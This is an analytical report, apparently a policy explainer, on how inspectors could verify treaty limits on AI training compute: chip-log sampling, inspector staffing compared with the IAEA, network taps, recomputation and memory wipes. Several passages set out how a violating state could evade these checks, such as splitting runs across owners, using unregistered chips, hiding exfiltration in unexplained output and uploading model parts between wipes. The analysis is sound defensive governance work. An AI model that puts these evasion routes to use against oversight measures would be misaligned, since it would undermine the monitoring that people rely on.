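The problem is smaller under MIRI's draft. Because of its approval rule, any snapshot taken after the first 1 percent of a secret 10²⁴ FLOP run would be evidence of a violation.

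To catch a run before it reached the threshold, inspectors would set H to a fraction of the threshold and check chips continuously instead of once a month, which would take more samples.

### Making the run longer or shorter

Using fewer chips for longer would do little to help an operator avoid detection. In the example, a run ten times as long would need only 382 chips, so each sampled chip would be a tenth as likely to have taken part, but inspectors would sample the stock in ten monitoring periods instead of one. If every participating chip had a snapshot, the chance of detection would fall from 90 to 89.6 percent. Shavit finds that the reduction stays below 5 percent even for runs 100 times as long.

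Using more chips for a shorter time makes the run easier to detect, because the same number of snapshots, about 11,500 in the example, is spread over more chips. In the 30-day run, about 3,600 chips have at least one snapshot. If the operator used 38,200 chips for three days, about 9,900 would have one. Checking 62 chips afterwards would then expose the run 99.8 percent of the time.

This is the reverse of random visits, where a three-day run is by far the hardest to catch. But inspectors would still find the run only after the model existed.

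More frequent snapshots would increase the chance of finding evidence on each chip, but they would slow lawful training. If each chip had one snapshot every ten days, a run on 3,820 chips would have a snapshot about every four minutes. The chips in a run depend on one another's results, so whenever one stops for a snapshot, the others may have to wait.

### Checking chips worldwide

A government could tell several companies to each contribute a small share of their chips to one secret training run. Inspectors who checked a single company would then find little evidence, because most of its chips would not have been used in the run. Shavit proposes sampling across all owners as if their chips belonged to one stock.

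To estimate the work involved, Shavit assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

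The number depends heavily on the threshold. The other rows below use the same assumptions.

| Size of run to catch (FLOP) | Chips to check a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | 2,300 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 232,000 | 232 |
| 10²⁶ | 23,000 | 23 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 4,600 | 5 |

At MIRI's limit, checking chips alone would require about eight times as many inspectors as the IAEA had, but five inspectors would be enough at the size of the largest known run.

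The number of chips to check also grows over time. It is proportional to the total computing power of the world's chips and inversely proportional to the threshold. If that computing power doubled in a year and the inspectorate cut the threshold by two thirds to keep up with better training methods, it would have to check six times as many chips.

### What could defeat the sampling

The design depends on logs that a government with unlimited physical access to its chips cannot secretly alter. Shavit accepts that such a government could defeat a chip's protections, but expects most attacks to leave physical damage that inspectors would notice, especially if the chip had tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would then find altered chips by sampling, the same way they find incriminating snapshots. The scheme would fail if an attack left no visible damage, or if a chipmaker had hidden a flaw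 in the firmware for a government.

Checking the transcripts is also an unsolved problem. Inspectors have to be sure that the operator cannot invent a harmless training history that leads to the same weights, and researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier method with a similar purpose. As a safeguard, the operator could commit to the training data before the run starts, but this is difficult with reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of the data during training. Developers rely on reinforcement learning much more now than when Shavit published the design.

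Shavit expects to exempt some chips from logging at first, because scientists use the same hardware for other work, such as climate models, and the firmware cannot easily detect whether a chip is training an AI model. The guarantee would cover only the remaining chips.

Unregistered chips are a bigger problem when the threshold is low. At 40 percent utilization, 325 unregistered H100s could reach MIRI's limit in 90 days. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same period would take about 163,000 H100s, which would be far harder to keep off the register. Sampling registered chips would not reveal unregistered ones. Similarly, Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that an early inspection system focused on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

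Baker recommends developing secure inspection methods for chips and setting up a limited verification system before a treaty needs them, since every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. Delay is a particular problem for AI chips because each one sold without the necessary security features may stay in use for years. When Shavit wrote in 2023, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked those features and might be impossible to upgrade or even locate. By late November 2026, the five largest data centers alone had the equivalent of about 4.9 million H100s. Firmware updates might add logging to some of these chips, but inspectors would need other ways to catch forbidden runs on the rest until operators upgraded or replaced them.

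## How many inspections AI sites would need, and the case for continuous monitoring

Monthly inspections of 100 large AI data centers would total 1,200 a year, less than half the number the IAEA already carries out at nuclear sites. Daily inspections would total about 12 times the IAEA's number. A low compute threshold would require nearly daily inspections of the biggest sites, so several proposals rely instead on resident inspectors or permanent instruments, though the instruments were not ready for this use in late 2026.

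### How many sites to inspect

Epoch AI's list from late November 2026 has 99 AI data centers. It covers only sites for which Epoch found enough public evidence, so the real number is higher. In 2023 Baker cited estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centers of all kinds, and presumed that far fewer held the most advanced AI chips. One market analyst thought the total had doubled in five years. The calculations below use 100 sites as a low case and 1,000 as a high case.

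The number of inspections also depends on the agreement's terms. MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters is 16 H100s, or two standard eight-chip servers, so many small owners could fall under the rules. Scher and colleagues want states to find existing chips and consolidate them in monitored facilities. Baker suggests that governments could limit how many AI data centers they authorize. Without such measures, every 1,000 additional small sites would add 4,000 inspections a year if inspectors visited quarterly.

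### Visits and staff

Suppose each visit takes a team of four one day, and each inspector spends 100 days a year on site and the rest on travel, preparation, analysis, training and leave. These figures are invented but easy to scale.

| Schedule | Visits a year, 100 sites | Inspector-days on site | Inspectors | Visits a year, 1,000 sites | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 400 | 1,600 | 16 | 4,000 | 160 |
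| Monthly | 1,200 | 4,800 | 48 | 12,000 | 480 |
| Weekly | 5,200 | 20,800 | 208 | 52,000 | 2,080 |
| Daily | 36,500 | 146,000 | 1,460 | 365,000 | 14,600 |

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. That is about 2.3 per facility. If there were 100 AI sites, the same number of visits would allow 30 a year at each, or one every 12 days. If there were 1,000 sites, each would get three a year.

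Thirty visits a year to each site is just above the 28 needed for a 90 percent chance of catching a run that stays visible for 30 days. The same chance of catching a run visible for three days would require 280 visits a year to each site, or 28,000 across 100 sites, more than nine times the IAEA's total. An inspectorate of ordinary size could therefore enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP at sites with around 100,000 H100s, but could not enforce MIRI's limit by visits alone.

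The staff numbers in the table may be too low. The IAEA did about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020 and had 280 active inspectors in 2021. That is roughly 10 inspections a year per inspector, whereas the table implies 25. At the IAEA's rate, monthly visits to 100 sites would take about 115 inspectors and weekly visits about 500.

One day is also short for a thorough visit. At the rate Shavit assumes, about four chips per inspector per day, the team would examine 16 chips at a site that might have a million. A full inventory would take much longer. Baker cites an IAEA account in which up to 10 inspectors take 7 to 14 days to check all the nuclear material at a large facility, usually once a year. If AI sites needed as much work, annual inventories at 100 of them by teams of 10 would take 7,000 to 14,000 inspector-days, more than a year of monthly one-day visits to the same sites.

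### What inspections would cost the operators

Baker estimated the burden of checking AI chips and compared it with that of nuclear inspections, looking at the number of inspections, the number of items examined and the output lost while equipment is out of use. Each AI figure was either lower than the nuclear one or less than ten times higher.

The calculation of lost output assumes that a serious violation needs 10,000 chips for a year. For a 90 percent chance of finding one of those chips, inspectors have to examine about 2.3 / 10,000 of the world's stock each year, or 0.023 percent. Baker assumes that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day. The loss is then

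0.023 percent × 100 / 365 ≈ 0.006 percent of all chip time

For comparison, Baker assumes that inspections stop the average nuclear energy facility for two days a year. Nuclear energy makes up 0.4 percent of the world economy, so these stoppages cost about 0.002 percent of world output. Even if AI chips produced everything in the world economy, inspecting them would cost only about three times as much as inspecting nuclear energy facilities.

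The result depends on the compute threshold. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, while 80 H100s perform about 10²⁴. To find a violation that small, inspectors would have to examine about 125 times as many chips, and the loss would rise to 0.8 percent of chip time. Operators would notice that loss, though it is still small compared with the loss from switching the chips off.

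Baker assumes that chips have built-in mechanisms that record or restrict what they do, and that inspectors only need to check that these are present and intact. The estimate does not cover the far more frequent visits needed to catch a run in progress on chips without such mechanisms.

### Finding inspectors and keeping secrets

Pay would make it difficult to recruit inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits employment to seven years. A technician can check serial numbers and seals, but judging whether records match the training that the operator declared requires someone AI companies would also want to hire.

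Keeping inspectors at AI sites around the clock would take a bigger staff than the IAEA's. Allowing for shifts and leave, a site would need about ten inspectors to keep two on duty at all times, so 100 sites would need about 1,000. At 30 per site, the number stationed at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty, 100 sites would need 3,000.

Paying each of the 1,000 inspectors $500,000 would cost $500 million a year, which is small next to the value of the hardware they would inspect. At the 2025 price of an H100, computing power equal to that of Colossus 2 alone would cost about $46 billion. The harder problem would be finding enough qualified people whom both sides would allow into the building.

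Operators will worry about what those people could learn. Baker points out that states have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all of them disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. However, a model is easier for an inspector to steal than a missile because it fits on a drive, and it is worth as much to a thief as to its owner. More frequent visits would give a spy among the inspectors more opportunities to steal a model.

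### Three proposals for watching a site

The main advantage of periodic visits is that an inspectorate could begin them soon. They require trained people, an agreed list of sites and a right of entry, and there are decades of experience with all three. They also leave no foreign equipment in the data center. Their weakness is that an operator with enough chips can finish a training run between visits.

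Scher and colleagues would close that gap from the start by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. They expect reliable checks to require this access until chips have tamper-resistant mechanisms that can distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. Such mechanisms would allow more uses of the chips with fewer inspections. The plan therefore needs the most inspectors at the beginning, when the inspectorate has had the least time to recruit them.

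Andersson Sundén and colleagues, in the Uppsala arms-control project, propose relying mainly on continuous monitoring, with inspections as a backup. Their network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and data that operators volunteer. Inspectors would make routine visits to the largest sites, and would also visit when something looked abnormal or a member state asked. Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states have been reluctant to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally.

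The Uppsala team bases its preference for remote monitoring on a database of 33 treaties, in which international inspectorates used it eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one state to another. This is good evidence that international bodies can operate cameras and sensors for decades, but much weaker evidence that the proposed data would reveal a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false positives. Software that combined several signals recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to disguise it.

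Outside monitoring is therefore useful for finding undeclared data centers and noticing large changes at known ones. An inspectorate needs people or instruments inside a busy data center to tell whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model.

### Recording traffic and repeating the work

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes instruments that an inspectorate could add to existing data centers. The main one is a network tap, a device that receives a copy of the data passing through a cable. Checking a request would work as follows:

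1. The tap calculates a hash of the traffic that enters and leaves a group of chips. It sends the inspectorate the hash but not the traffic.
2. The operator stores the traffic, or keeps what is needed to reproduce it, and records what work each part of it belongs to.
3. The inspectorate later picks hashes at random. For each one, the operator has to produce traffic that matches it.
4. Computers in a sealed-off room at the data center repeat the declared work and compare the result with the recorded one.
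5. If everything matches, the inspectorate learns only that the sample passed.

If 1 percent of a site's answers come from forbidden work, a random sample of 300 answers would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, even if the site handles millions of requests a day. The operator also cannot secretly change or delete records before a check, because the inspectorate already has their hashes. Inspectors could recheck old records years later with better software.

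Repeating the work also limits how much data an operator can smuggle out in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* measures that amount by how well a permitted calculation predicts each token that leaves. If it predicts the tokens perfectly, they can't carry a hidden message.

However, taps on a chip group's outside links do not record what the chips send to one another, so the group could train a model internally and keep the result in its memory. Inspectors could also tap the internal cables, but these carry far more data. Cankaya therefore proposes resource accounting and memory wipes as additional defenses.

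### How often to wipe the memory

In a memory wipe, the inspectorate makes a server fill its memory with random data that it cannot compress. The inspectorate then requests randomly chosen pieces of the data and times the replies. If the server had kept a hidden model, some of the data would not fit, and the server would have to fetch or recalculate it, which would slow its replies. After the test, the operator reloads the permitted model.

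Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* explains why a treaty might need such wipes very often. Limits on the connections between chips slow pretraining a great deal, but reinforcement learning is harder to block because most of the work is producing attempts at tasks, which looks like inference. A violator could produce attempts on its declared chips and adjust the weights in a secret data center that holds 5 percent of its chips.

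The violator would still have to get new versions of the model into the declared servers and the attempts out. In prototypes of the rechecking method, about 1 percent of output can differ from the repeated calculation without looking suspicious. That may be enough to get useful attempts out, since a developer can learn nearly as much from a small selection of the best ones as from all of them.

Frequent wipes would counter the other half of this scheme. If the inspectorate limited each rack of servers to 100 kilobytes a second, uploading a 3-gigabyte part of a new model would take 3 × 10⁹ / 10⁵ = 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours. If the inspectorate also wiped the rack every few minutes, the upload would never finish. For each part to upload within a minute, it would have to be about 5 megabytes, so a violator would have to divide a 100-gigabyte model into 20,000 independent parts. Clymer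 knows of no work that has done this with a near-frontier model.

Clymer concludes that wipes would have to come every few minutes unless another check was strong enough. Either of the following would do:

- The inspectorate can account for more than 95 percent of the servers' computation or memory.
- Rechecking leaves less than 0.01 percent of the output unexplained, a hundredth of what the prototypes allow.

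Clymer expects any one of the three measures to delay a violator by at least a year with current training methods, but does not predict this for a case where AI systems are speeding up research.

Wiping every few minutes does not look practical with the methods available. Cankaya estimates that erasing the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and the disks take hours. If a wipe took 20 minutes, wiping once a day would take up 1.4 percent of the chips' time, and wiping every hour would take up a third. The wipe also has to be almost complete, because someone could hide a 1-gigabyte model in 0.005 percent of the memory of a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each.

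Daily wipes would still hinder some violations. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying a trillion-weight model off a single rack would take 231 days at two bytes per weight, so a rack that had trained such a model by itself would lose it at the next wipe. But a violator doing reinforcement learning with 3-gigabyte parts would have about 16 hours of useful time after each upload.

### Were the tools ready in late 2026?

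The engineering company Amodo was building a pilot that combined network taps and repeated calculation on one rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, so a lot of engineering would remain even if the pilot succeeded. Clymer knew of no prototype that met any of the three standards, but later added that some of the measures would probably have prototypes within months. Clymer considered memory accounting and repeated calculation the most workable.

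Sensors outside the chip have also improved. The supply-current monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* depends on a complete recording of permitted work. When the researchers left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97 percent of ordinary idle time. An inspectorate would notice that mistake, but if an operator trained a model during the recording, the monitor would fail without raising an alarm.

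Cryptography may eventually replace some of the repeated calculations. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports work on proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, and suggests that they could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Each proof covers only one answer and cannot rule out that the same chips also did other work, so the inspectorate would still need to account for the chips' remaining time.

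Counters built into chips would take longest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop chips that reliably count their own operations, and 4 more years before enough of them are in use. Harack and colleagues estimated about five years for data center checks. They describe a scheme with special-purpose devices in each data center and a jointly checked facility for confidential calculations.

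David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, concludes from the state of the tools that if states paused training by treaty now, they would probably have to close data centers and rely on inspectors and satellites for checks. The data centers could reopen later, once verification tools improved. Periodic visits would work much better while the sites were closed, since any busy accelerator would be a violation. But the world would lose its AI services in the meantime, and few governments would accept that.

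Many of the new tools check only whether chips are doing inference with permitted models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most technical and political effort into these tools. They could support a complete pause on training, but an agreement that allows some training would also require checks on that training, which are technically harder. MIRI's draft would require such checks because it allows approved runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP.

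### Espionage and the worst case

Monitoring instruments inside a data center could be used to spy. A tap handles customers' data and perhaps model weights, and the operator has no reason to trust hardware from a rival state. In Cankaya's design, the operator receives a copy of everything that leaves the tap and recalculates the hashes. The operator also retransmits the signal through its own equipment, which removes any message hidden in the timing or the light. The room where calculations are repeated is a bigger risk because its computers process the secret data directly, but it might need only three racks, which the operator can guard closely.

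The inspectorate, in turn, worries that the operator will tamper with the instruments. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and Cankaya says they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In this design, each side therefore uses its own computers, and the two sides compare results.

Ankit Panda, a nuclear weapons policy analyst, and a coauthor warn against designing verification only for the worst case. An inspectorate that waited until its tools could catch cheating by the most capable state would have nothing to use on other states in the meantime, and would gain no experience to learn from. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise argues that hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence.

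Cankaya assumes a state-level opponent but reaches a partly similar conclusion. A violator that wants to stay hidden has to get past every check every time, so several imperfect checks can be enough. This argument is persuasive for a state that fears exposure, but the checks offer little protection against a state that is willing to be caught after it has the model. A low compute threshold makes that choice easier because the training run is so short.

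### What visits would still do

Under continuous monitoring, inspectors would visit mainly to check the monitoring itself. Cankaya proposes that guards, cameras or sensors watch the perimeter, the people who enter, and the instruments' cables at all times. Inspectors would examine random samples of the optical parts, sensors and seals. They would also confirm who made each device and could be present when the operator records permitted work for a power monitor.

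The interval between these visits no longer has to be shorter than a training run, provided the instruments are working. If a tap stops sending hashes, the inspectorate knows at once and can send a team. A broken seal stays broken, so a visit months later can still reveal it. A bypass that sets off no alarm is dangerous because the operator could finish a run before the next visit, and the inspectors would find only the tampering. Guards or cameras at the cables would have to detect such a bypass sooner.

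Inspectors would also have to count chips, because an operator could move some to a secret site. Baker describes a simple check in which inspectors choose serial numbers from the register and the operator must show them those chips. The table assumes that a site has 100,000 H100s and that the operator runs the missing chips elsewhere at 40 percent utilization.

| Chips missing | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Serial numbers to check for 90% detection |
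|---|---|---|---|
| 325 | 90 days | 25 years | About 710 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | About 230 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.6 months | About 22 |

Quarterly chip counts would be frequent enough in all three cases for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Under MIRI's limit, they would be too infrequent if the operator removed 1,000 chips or more, so the exits would also need cameras. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, which would be hard to get past a camera unnoticed.

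The routine work would be manageable. Sending four inspectors to each of 100 sites for two days every quarter would take 400 visits and 3,200 inspector-days a year, which is full-time work for 32 people under the earlier assumptions. Annual inventories, round-the-clock guards and alarms would add to that. If each site had one alarm a month that only a visit could resolve, the inspectorate would need to make 1,200 more visits a year, three times the routine number. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms beforehand and agree on how to investigate them, so that they can tell a faulty chip from an attempt to cheat.
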